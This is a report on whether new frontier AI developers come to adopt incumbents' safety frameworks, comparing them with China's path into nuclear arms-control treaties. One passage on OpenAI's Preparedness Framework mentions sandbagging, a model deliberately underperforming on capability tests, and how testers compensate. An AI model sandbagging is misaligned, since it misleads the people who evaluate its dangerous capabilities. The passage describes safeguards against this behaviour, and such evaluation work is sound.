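# Do new frontier AI developers become socialized into existing safety norms?

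## The safety practices and what it means to be socialized into them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led a new kind of self-regulation, testing their models for dangerous abilities before release and beginning to write down what they would do if they found any. Other companies in North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia have since reached the frontier or come close to it. Scholars of international relations have long asked why states come to follow rules they had no part in writing, such as those on nuclear weapons or human rights. The same question now applies to AI companies and to states that want their own frontier models.

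In this report, a norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for a given kind of actor. The incumbents are the developers that helped set the first frontier safety practices in 2023, mainly the three above. A newcomer is a company or state that reached or approached the frontier when those practices already existed.

### What a newcomer finds in place

A developer's staff run dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. The developer ties the results to a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. At launch it releases a system card (Google calls its version a model card), which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It also lets outsiders test the model, often through red-teaming, where experts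 try to make it misbehave. It may stage the release, giving a small group access before everyone else, and it promises to hold back a model that it cannot make safe.

These practices took shape around models that developers host on their own servers. They fit less easily with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. A company can restrict access to a hosted model after discovering an unexpected problem, but it cannot recall files that others have already copied.

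### One framework, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) shows how the parts connect. OpenAI starts by choosing which capabilities to track. Each must meet five conditions: it has a plausible causal path to severe harm, it can be measured, and the harm would be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irremediable. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

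For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes who could do what with the capability, and uses it to set two thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

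Developers then test the model, both during development and before release. They try to find everything it can do, because a weak result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. OpenAI also allows for sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. In that case, OpenAI's staff either work around the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

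If a model crosses the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have security controls against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse before outside customers get access, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. High in self-improvement requires only the security controls. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any area, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

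OpenAI decides internally whether to release a model, and nobody outside the company can veto the decision. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The company also wrote the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results.

The Critical threshold was hypothetical for more than two and a half years. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. Eleven days later, it disclosed that it was rewriting the framework because models were nearing or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI is therefore already revising the rules that were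 available to newcomers in 2025.

### From three companies to twelve

Governments helped to spread the practices almost from the start. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. The companies promised:

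- internal and external red-teaming, including for biological, chemical and cyber risks
- information sharing with one another and with governments
- protection of unreleased model weights
- rewards for outsiders who report flaws
- watermarks or similar marks on AI-made audio and images
- public reports on each major new model
- research on societal risks
- work on problems such as cancer and climate change

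The voluntary commitments included no thresholds and no promise to hold a model back. Eight more companies signed them in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

That same month Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version on 18 December, and Google DeepMind (2024) with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured a pledge from sixteen companies that spread the idea of safety frameworks well beyond these three developers. The signatories included xAI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China.

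The pledge, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens by repeating the White House list almost item by item, then goes much further. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. In the extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The Seoul commitments also cover any model that matches the most advanced ones. The 2023 White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a latecomer that merely caught up with GPT-4 had no obligations under them.

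The incumbents knew they were spreading their own practices to other developers. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, welcomed the pledge as a step towards "broader implementation of safety practices" and cited OpenAI's framework as the example. Her statement appears in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

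Four more companies joined just before the Paris summit: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China (MLex, 2025). By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). All twelve had signed at Seoul or joined later, but none of the three Chinese signatories was among them.

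METR, a research non-profit that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, has compared the twelve documents. It listed nine elements shared by the three incumbents' frameworks and then looked for them in the others. The table gives the counts from the March and December 2025 editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Without it in December |
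|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards at deployment | 11 | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out full capability | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
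| Set timing for tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | none |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | 12 | none |

Among the nine companies outside the original three, only Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine elements by December. Every company plans to update its policy and accepts some form of oversight, both of which are easy to put in writing. Fewer commit to thorough tests or to stopping development, promises that could one day delay a product.

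METR's comparison has two limits. It covers only what companies wrote, and a company can write a halting condition it never intends to use. It also compares later frameworks against the incumbents' documents, so it can show what later frameworks lack but not what they add.

The twelve also include both late adopters and newcomers. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are late adopters, established developers that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 alongside the incumbents but published frameworks only around the Paris deadline. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is a newcomer because it built its way to the frontier while the practices were already forming. Only a case like xAI's can show whether the group draws in newcomers. Meta had watched the norm develop from close by, so its delay looks like reluctance or low priority rather than ignorance, and when it did publish, it was an insider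 changing its mind or its calculation.

### Playing the part and believing in it

In *Socialization and Organized Political Violence*, the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel (2013) uses a 1969 definition of socialization as the process of inducting actors into the norms and rules of a given community, with internalization as its endpoint. An actor has internalized a norm when it follows the norm because it thinks the norm is right or takes it for granted.

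Actors often stop short of that endpoint. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel 2005), which introduces a set of studies on European institutions, therefore distinguishes two types of socialization. In type I, an actor learns the role the group expects of it and acts accordingly, whether or not it agrees. In type II, the actor accepts the group's norms as the right thing to do, and may come to share the group's interests or even its identity. In both types, the actor no longer calculates each time whether compliance serves its interests.

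In a type I AI company, staff might produce a system card because they know a frontier launch comes with one, much as they would prepare a press release. A type II company would run the tests behind the card even if no outsider ever asked to see them. A third company might publish a card only because a large customer insists on it, and would stop if the customer lost interest. By Checkel's definitions, this third company has not been socialized, because it is still calculating what it gains by complying. All three companies' cards could look the same at launch.

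*Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe, 2005) uses surveys of senior European Commission officials from 1996 and 2002 to test whether working there had taught them to put the European interest first. The Commission should have favoured socialization, and support for the norm was fairly high. But that support came mostly from the officials' national backgrounds, party loyalties and earlier careers, and the Commission itself had added little. Hooghe warns that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour, and that anyone who claims to have found socialization must first rule out self-selection, selective recruitment and self-interest. According to Checkel, older studies of armies failed to do this and credited military life with values that the recruits had held before they enlisted.

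The warning applies to AI companies too, since one whose founders already worried about catastrophic risk may publish a strict framework on its first day without having learned anything from the incumbents. Hooghe also reports a reason to expect more socialization among newcomers than among late adopters. People in an unfamiliar setting tend to be disoriented and keen to conform, while those with long experience change slowly. But a new company is probably not a newcomer in this sense, because it may hire experienced people from its first week.

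### Four questions to put to the record

Hooghe could question officials in confidence, but outsiders can seldom do this with the leaders of an AI company. They have to look for situations in which rival explanations predict different conduct. Checkel's *Why Comply?* describes the basic divide in his field between rationalists, who explain compliance by coercion, costs and material incentives, and constructivists, who explain it by social learning and norms. The possibilities for AI developers are somewhat more specific. A newcomer may adopt a practice because argument and evidence have persuaded it, or it may emulate established actors without weighing the practice afresh. It may want status with a group whose opinion it values, or it may be yielding to law, customers or threats. It may also reject the practice as a device that serves the incumbents. Four questions help to distinguish these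 possibilities.

The date when a new developer adopts a safety framework can help show why it did so. A company persuaded by evidence should adopt one when the evidence changes, for instance after its own tests turn up something alarming. A company imitating its peers adopts one after they do, and a company under pressure adopts one near a deadline. METR had three frameworks to compare in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025, with the Seoul deadline falling in between. This cluster is hard to explain as twelve companies changing their minds independently. It could reflect either pressure or imitation, because everyone else was also publishing around the deadline. Dates after 2025 are even harder to interpret because California and the European Union have now written such frameworks into their rules.

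If a company copies existing frameworks wholesale, especially passages that do not suit its products, that suggests emulation. Reworking the text suggests that someone thought about the content, though their aim may have been to promise less. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells to businesses, wrote a framework that covers malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code but leaves out biological weapons, which dominate most other frameworks. When Cohere signed the commitments at Seoul, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns, so the framework at least matches a view the company already held. xAI's framework uses weaker language than Meta's. It sets out procedures that xAI "may utilize", while Meta writes that it "will stop development". Similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, because every signatory had the same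 Seoul instructions to follow. Incumbents can also borrow from late adopters. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its five conditions for tracking a capability.

**Does the company comply when compliance is costly or unobserved?** Publishing a policy is easy and public, whereas postponing a profitable model loses revenue, and outsiders can barely see the work of guarding model weights against theft. If a company keeps up the visible practices and neglects the hidden ones, it is probably seeking standing or responding to pressure. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between what an actor formally adopts and what it does. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which companies did best on watermarking and worst on weight security, a pattern that fits decoupling. But a company may also fail at security because security is hard, so a lapse is stronger evidence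 of decoupling when the company had the means to comply and chose not to.

**Does the practice persist if incumbents loosen their own rules?** A company that only imitates incumbents should loosen its rules too, and one that complies for status loses its reason to do so once the companies it admires stop caring. A company that has internalized the norm has reason to continue alone. Persistence is therefore good evidence of belief, but loosening is weaker evidence against it, because a convinced company might still relax if it concluded that restraint by one developer protects nobody while rivals press ahead. Incumbents also tighten their rules. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new tier of capability levels to its framework in April 2026, so a newcomer that still follows the 2025 text may have stood firm or may have stopped paying attention.

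## The view that newcomers are persuaded

Newcomers may be persuaded of safety norms years after they commit to them. A company or government may sign for some other reason and hire people to carry out its commitments, and those people may later come to believe in the norms and have a say in policy. This is more plausible than persuasion before signing, and the history of nuclear weapons partly supports it.

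### How a norm becomes a habit

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about proper conduct, persuade an initial group of states to adopt the norm. One was the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, who campaigned after the battle of Solferino in 1859 for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. The first Geneva Convention followed. Once enough states have adopted a norm, it reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly, in a "cascade". States that already follow it praise or criticise the others, which adopt it because they want legitimacy, belonging or esteem. In the last stage, internalization, the norm is so familiar that hardly anyone debates it.

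Women's suffrage followed this course. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of those then existing, to give women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years, including some with no domestic movement demanding it. Finnemore and Sikkink treat adoption by a third of states as a rough minimum for tipping, but add that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The campaign against landmines gained a lot from the support of Britain and France, which produced them, but little from countries that neither made nor used them. For the same reason, a safety pledge from a company far behind the AI frontier adds little to a safety norm.

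The scheme fits the persuasion view poorly. It puts persuasion at the start, among the founders, and newcomers usually arrive later, when pressure to conform is already the main influence. The companies that signed at Seoul in 2024 look more like part of a cascade than like companies that had just been persuaded. So the view has to rest on the third stage, in which an actor that has already adopted a norm comes to believe in it.

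Finnemore and Sikkink describe two ways newcomers can be persuaded. The first is through professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and economists what to value as well as how to do their jobs. An organisation that hires them takes on their values too. When Mediterranean governments agreed to clean up the sea, ecologists persuaded them to set up new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. The second is through habit. People who work together on technical tasks for years learn to trust one another, and their values can change without anyone planning it. Unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, which diplomats call track 2, may work this way.

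A norm that everyone takes for granted is hard to observe because nobody mentions it, but exceptions are easier to spot. When the United States explained why it still needed landmines in South Korea, it acknowledged that a norm against them existed, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Similarly, an AI developer that gives reasons for releasing a model without a system card has at least recognised that people expect one.

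### When argument changes minds

*Social States* (2008), by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, examines Chinese diplomats in international security forums between 1980 and 2000. It separates three processes that other scholars had grouped together as socialization. In mimicking, a newcomer copies the others because it is still unfamiliar with the setting. In social influence, it responds to praise and shame. Only the third process, persuasion, changes the newcomer's own preferences.

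In an article of 2001, Johnston had worked out when to expect persuasion and when to expect social influence. Four conditions favour persuasion:

- **The problem is new.** People with no settled position have less to defend and more reason to think an argument through.
- **The group is small and expert.** Members can talk at length, and their superiors tend to leave technical matters to them.
- **Contact is repeated.** An unwelcome argument seldom works the first time.
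- **The messenger is trusted.** People listen to someone they regard as one of their own who also knows the subject.

Praise and shame, by contrast, work better in front of a large audience. This matters for AI because the best-known commitments came out of public summits. A summit that ends with sixteen companies signing a pledge is well designed for social influence but not for changing anyone's mind. Any persuasion probably happens in smaller meetings before or afterwards.

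### China and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to pass theirs on and to work towards disarmament. China, one of the five, spent more than two decades attacking the treaty. In the 1960s its declared policy was to support the spread of nuclear weapons to break the superpowers' hegemony, according to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*. *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022) recounts that China's leaders saw the treaty as protecting an American and Soviet monopoly and presented their opposition as a stand on behalf of the Third World.

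China's practice matched its rhetoric. In the early 1980s Chinese firms sold nuclear equipment and materials to would-be nuclear states without requiring inspections, and China directly assisted Pakistan's weapons programme. Its position then shifted in steps. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, in 1984, acceded to the NPT in 1992, and in 1997 joined the Zangger Committee, where supplier countries coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. China issued a statement of reservations when it acceded to the NPT, as the Chinese diplomat Sha Zukang recalled in an interview published by the Wilson Center (2016).

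Between the denunciations and the accession, China acquired people whose job was to understand arms control. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) describes how this happened, based largely on interviews in Beijing. Around 1982, China's military intelligence department began sending officers to Geneva with the Chinese delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, at first just to learn the subject. They followed the negotiations and wrote analyses for senior commanders. More than twenty had rotated through by the time Medeiros wrote. Pan Zhenqiang, a military academic, served on the delegation in 1982 and spent a year at Stanford University, then made arms control part of the research programme at China's National Defence University. He later argued in print that arms control served the army's own interests.

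Chinese officials also got to know one another in Geneva. A retired diplomat told Medeiros that on his first trip there he met, for the first time, colleagues from the army and the defence industry who worked on arms control. In October 1986 more than fifty specialists gathered at the seaside resort of Beidaihe for China's first large conference on the subject. From 1988 foreigners attended a seminar held every two years. The first had 58 Chinese and 8 foreign experts, and the one in 2000 had 97 Chinese and 50 foreigners. The American participants used these meetings to introduce ideas such as taking missiles off alert, and the Chinese gradually began to talk openly about matters they had avoided, including missile exports.

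Johnston's conditions fit this history well. The group was small and met repeatedly, most of its members were new to the subject, and they heard the arguments from fellow scientists and officers as well as from foreign governments. But much of the growth came after China decided to join the treaty. Weapons scientists played little part in these exchanges until the 1990s, and the regular arrangements for consulting specialists date mostly from the same decade. The specialists' influence probably explains what China did inside the treaty better than why it joined.

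Johnston found his clearest case of persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific that first met in 1994. It worked by consensus and imposed no binding duties. Chinese diplomats at first suspected that others would use it against China, but within a few years some of them were arguing inside their own government for more talks of this kind. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) gives some outside support for this account. In August 1995 the forum encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policy, and about three months later China issued a white paper on arms control. A Foreign Ministry official traced the fuller paper of 1998 directly to China's participation in the forum. Yet other officials said that the warm foreign reception of the first paper had encouraged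 the second, which is social influence rather than persuasion. The army also remained conservative about openness.

### Did China's interests change instead?

A sceptic can explain China's accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without anyone having changed their mind. The Soviet collapse removed the common enemy that had held China and the United States together. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, China was isolated and needed to repair its image, while its economic plans depended on American markets and technology. Gill and Medeiros treat the accession as part of the diplomatic offensive that followed. France announced in June 1991 that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it.

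China also faced direct pressure. In the spring of 1991 the American press revealed that China was building a research reactor in Algeria without IAEA inspection. China's Foreign Ministry replied that inspection was not required because the contract dated from 1983, before China joined the agency. Members of Congress were then debating whether to renew China's favourable trade terms, and Senator Joseph Biden called China a "rogue elephant". Within days Algeria promised to admit inspectors. China's legislature approved joining the NPT that December. Medeiros, whose work is the best source on the specialists, nonetheless gives American incentives and threats a leading role in the change.

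Defenders of persuasion can answer with a comparison from Medeiros's own evidence. The United States pressed China on both nuclear and missile exports, over the same years and with similar tools, and won substantial concessions on nuclear exports but much smaller ones on missiles. If pressure explained everything, the results should have been roughly similar. Medeiros attributes the difference partly to how far China had accepted each norm. This is the best evidence for persuasion in the Chinese case, but it isn't conclusive, because the missile norm also met stronger commercial resistance. Several missile makers had been short of state funds and had designed models specifically for export.

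A second reply is that Chinese officials disagreed about what China's interests were. The arms trader Polytechnologies told the Foreign Ministry that raising money for China's modernisation came before foreign relations. By late 1997 the ministry's side was winning some of these disputes. China agreed to stop selling cruise missiles to Iran although the manufacturers objected and lost revenue, and a year earlier it had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests despite the misgivings of its weapons scientists. Changes in the world are not enough to settle such arguments unless someone makes the case, and by the 1990s China had people who could do so.

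Gill and Medeiros found that the public record of the test-ban debate explained the decision in terms of national interest, with little sign that leaders had adopted a cooperative view of security. This is evidence against persuasion among the leaders, but it shows little about whether the specialists were persuaded, because an official who believes in a norm will naturally appeal to the national interest when trying to convince a boss who doesn't.

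The last reply is that China made some sacrifices without getting anything in return, but the evidence for this is thin. In 1997 China gave up new nuclear trade with Iran, and in return the United States activated a dormant agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their nuclear industry hardly needed the deal because Russia, France and Canada already supplied reactor technology, so the material reward was small. But the same officials said China made the decision to improve relations with Washington, so it did get something in return. A better example is the arms-control department that the Foreign Ministry opened in 1997 and then enlarged while the rest of the bureaucracy was shrinking, since governments do not usually give scarce posts to work they regard as mere display.

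Some of China's later conduct is hard to explain if it had internalized arms control norms. Chinese officials treated several pledges as political commitments that depended on relations with the United States, and American plans for missile defence weakened their support for arms control generally. Some diplomats, officers and scientists seem to have been persuaded, while the leaders above them were still calculating their interests. Even this limited persuasion could matter a great deal, because the specialists drafted the positions the leaders chose from.

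Other research suggests that China was not an exception. *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence* (2007) compared pairs of states over time and found strong statistical support for the idea that shared membership of international organisations makes states' interests more alike. Persuasion would produce this convergence, but steady social pressure could too. Many people in Washington have since concluded that decades of engagement failed to change China's preferences, but Johnston (2021) disputes this in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China*.

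### Five countries and the bomb

In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), Rublee asks why countries that could have built nuclear weapons, or tried to, ended up without them. Her cases are Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. She divides restraint into three kinds. The first is persuasion, in which a state's preferences change. The second is social conformity, in which the state keeps its preferences but wants the social benefits of compliance or fears the social penalties for defiance. The third is identification, in which the state follows someone important to it, out of desire or habit.

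From the outside, all three look the same, because the country has no bomb in any of them. As with AI companies, an observer can tell them apart only when the praise stops or the admired role model changes course. Two of the five countries illustrate the distinctions. Sweden pursued a weapons option for years, debated it in public, and abandoned it in the 1960s without a foreign power forcing it to, which makes it a plausible case of persuasion. Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 but ran a secret weapons programme until 2003, when it gave the programme up in the hope of ending its isolation. Its first three decades in the treaty are a case of decoupling, and its change of course looks like conformity at most.

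Egypt, Japan and West Germany are harder to classify. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 although its neighbour Israel had nuclear weapons and had not joined, which is difficult to explain by security alone. Japan and West Germany both relied on American protection, so conviction, deference to an ally and self-interest all favoured the same policy. Rublee, in *Taking Stock of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, uses Japan to show how the nonproliferation norm influenced policymakers. But a state can have all three motives at once, for example if its public is persuaded while its ministers mostly defer to Washington.

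Rublee warns that if the social mechanisms behind nuclear restraint decay, states that have forgone nuclear weapons may reconsider. This suggests she does not think most of them have been permanently persuaded.

### Scientists' dialogues and researchers who change jobs

AI safety easily meets Johnston's first condition. The dangers are new, few governments or companies had fixed positions on them in 2023, and even experts disagree about the facts. Small, repeated meetings of trusted people also exist. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on Cold War precedents to advise on how to run them. It recommends a neutral place such as Singapore or Switzerland, confidentiality about who said what, time to socialise, and joint work on technical questions rather than bargaining. Inviting the same people back builds stronger relationships but reaches fewer people.

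The most prominent series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its conveners include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading Western AI researchers, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The group first met in England in October 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. At the Beijing meeting, two months before the Seoul summit, participants agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval and that none should give substantial help in building weapons of mass destruction. The red lines overlap heavily with the capabilities that OpenAI and other incumbents test for, and scientists highly respected in China had signed them.

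It is less clear what this shows about persuasion. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people who are already keen to work on safety. That is sensible for a productive meeting, but a joint statement may then record only what the participants already thought. Hooghe raised the same self-selection problem about European officials. The dialogues also draw mainly on academics and policy experts, who do not decide when a company releases a model. China's officers in Geneva, by contrast, reported to the people who made the decisions. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer links to their government than American participants do, as Soviet scientists did at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. Those links may limit what they can say at the dialogues, but could also help them pass arguments on to their government.

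Researchers who change jobs carry norms into companies more directly. They bring test methods, professional friendships and a sense of what a responsible launch involves. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and then to a new company, Thinking Machines Lab, in 2025. An organisation can adopt a norm this way without anyone changing their mind, much as the Mediterranean governments became greener by hiring ecologists.

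However, hiring from incumbents is not enough. xAI's founding team included former staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, yet its framework still had the gaps METR found. The recruits' influence depends on their profession and how much authority they get. Finnemore and Sikkink note that economists at the World Bank resisted anti-poverty norms because the benefits were hard to quantify. Engineers whose careers depend on benchmark scores might resist safety work for a similar reason.

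### How a persuaded newcomer would behave

If a newcomer adopts a framework from conviction, the order of events within the company should be more telling than the date on the policy. China, for example, was sending people to disarmament talks in Geneva about ten years before it joined the NPT. An AI company on this path would hire safety researchers and run tests first, then publish a framework once they had something to say. A company that publishes at the deadline and hires the staff afterwards probably had another motive, although those staff may later convince it.

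If a company has been persuaded by the existing safety norms, its framework should differ from the incumbents', because people who understand why a threshold exists can adapt it to their products, drop what doesn't apply and add dangers that the incumbents missed. A developer of open-weight models, for instance, would have to explain what it will do about a model it can't withdraw once it is released. Some of these changes should make the policy stricter for the company, so persuasion is a poor explanation if every change makes it more lenient.

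If newcomers are persuaded, they should take as much care over costly work that outsiders can't see, such as guarding model weights, as over their system cards. But China's record suggests that they will believe strongly in some norms and only weakly in closely related ones, so careful testing of models for biological weapons risks would not guarantee good security.

The view's boldest prediction is that a persuaded company will keep its rules when the incumbents relax theirs. The nuclear precedent is least encouraging here, because Chinese support for arms control weakened quickly when American policy changed. The outcome would depend largely on whether the company's specialists had persuaded its leaders by then or were still only advising them.

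## The view that newcomers imitate or seek standing

A company can publish a safety framework even if nobody there has thought hard about whether frameworks work. Its leaders may have noticed that every serious developer has one, or they may not want journalists to single them out for lacking one. In *How to Influence States*, the legal scholars Goodman and Jinks (2004) group both motives under acculturation, the process by which an actor adopts the beliefs and behaviour of the surrounding culture. They treat it as a third way states change one another's conduct, alongside coercion and persuasion.

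Acculturation depends on the newcomer's relation to the group much more than on the content of the norm, whereas persuasion depends on the quality of the argument. This affects treaty design. A treaty that relies on coercion might exclude badly behaved states until they reform, making membership a reward. Goodman and Jinks lean towards admitting them early, because the group puts little pressure on states outside it. The Seoul summit worked roughly like this, since most of the sixteen companies that signed there had no framework at the time.

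Acculturation covers two mechanisms that predict different conduct. An emulator doesn't know what to do, so it copies those who seem to know. A status-seeker may know what it would like to do but wants the group's approval more. If nobody could see which practices a company followed, an emulator would still copy because it would still need an answer, but a status-seeker would have no reason left to comply. If someone published solid evidence about which safety tests work, an emulator could stop copying, while a status-seeker would keep conforming to the group.

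### Copying those who seem to know

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike through coercion, shared professional training and imitation, even when this does not make them more efficient. Organisations are more likely to imitate others when they understand a technology poorly or cannot agree on their goals. One of the paper's examples of imitation is late nineteenth-century Japan, which modelled its army and courts on those of France and its navy and postal service on Britain's.

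This kind of uncertainty is common in AI safety. A start-up that has to decide when its model becomes too useful to a bioterrorist has no settled answer to consult, but it can check where OpenAI and Anthropic drew the line. DiMaggio and Powell add that consultants spread organisational models. METR's comparison of safety frameworks could have the same effect, whether or not METR intended it to.

John Meyer and colleagues applied the idea to states in *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997). They argue that if an unknown society were discovered on an island, it would soon have the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations and official statistics on its economy. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, describes the mechanism as the spread of scripts, ready-made ways of handling a problem that people come to take for granted. A real example is the spread of national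 science bureaucracies, which dozens of countries set up between the 1950s and the 1970s. Martha Finnemore found in 1993 that neither the number of scientists in a country nor its research spending explained when it set one up. The better explanation was that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, had begun to teach governments that a modern state needs a science bureaucracy.

The history of American city government suggests that early adopters of a reform act on need and later ones copy. Before about 1915, the cities that replaced patronage with a civil service were mostly trying to solve their own particular problems, and a city's characteristics predicted whether it would adopt the reform. Among later adopters those characteristics no longer predicted adoption, because by then people expected a proper city to have a civil service. If AI follows the same course, the safety frameworks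 of 2023 should reflect what worried each developer, and those of 2025 should reflect what people expect a frontier developer to have. But city employees also stood to gain from civil service protection, and there is evidence that they drove its adoption where they had enough influence. A company's safety staff gain authority from a framework, so they may likewise be part of the reason a company adopts one late.

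Copied structures often have little effect on how an organisation works. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism Diffusion and Decoupling* reviews decades of research on "rationalized myths", widely shared beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like. Meyer and Rowan's *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977) explains why such beliefs lead to decoupling. An organisation needs the approval that the expected structures bring, but these can conflict with getting its work done, so its managers let a gap open between the formal structure and the daily work. In an AI company, this could happen without anyone planning it if the framework requires testing at fixed points in training while the engineers work to a launch date.

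Johnston found a more productive kind of copying among China's diplomats after China joined the Conference on Disarmament in 1980. They learned to draft working papers and argue technical points instead of making speeches, because the other delegations worked that way. The Foreign Ministry then needed experts to produce the papers, and those experts lobbied for staying in the talks.

Copying doesn't always make a field uniform. Beckert argues that the forces DiMaggio and Powell identified can also make organisations less alike. A new developer has to choose whom to copy, and a company that releases open weights may well copy other open-weight developers before it copies Anthropic.

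### China signs the test ban

Johnston's main evidence for status-seeking is China's 1996 signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. China was an unlikely supporter because it had carried out fewer than fifty tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would freeze a large American lead. The political scientist Rohan Mukherjee notes in *Ascending Order* (2022) that China had long regarded test-ban proposals as ploys by the larger nuclear powers to preserve their advantage.

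The CTBT negotiations ran in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. They were the first major talks on a multilateral disarmament treaty that China attended from beginning to end, according to the Stanford CISAC report *China and the CTBT Negotiations*. China kept testing once or twice a year throughout the talks (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*). It pushed for an exemption for peaceful explosions, such as those used in engineering, and a high bar for on-site inspections. In the summer of 1996 it dropped its demand for the exemption, at least for the time being, and accepted a compromise on inspections.

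China held its last test on 29 July 1996 and promised the same day to join the other powers' moratorium, which left India as the only real obstacle to the treaty, according to TIME's *No More Nukes?* (1996). The UN General Assembly approved the text in September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes in its own account that China signed second, after the United States.

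Johnston explains the decision by China's wish to look like a responsible great power. The decision went against the army, which wanted to finish its weapons programme, while the diplomats looked for compromises that would spare China disgrace. Criticism from non-Western states hurt China most. It had presented itself for decades as the champion of the developing world, so it could not dismiss developing countries' condemnation of its tests as self-serving, as it could American complaints.

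Persuasion does not explain why China signed the nuclear test ban, because a government that thought testing was wrong would hardly have kept testing until eight weeks before it signed. Emulation does not explain it either, because China's negotiators knew what they wanted and had fought for it clause by clause.

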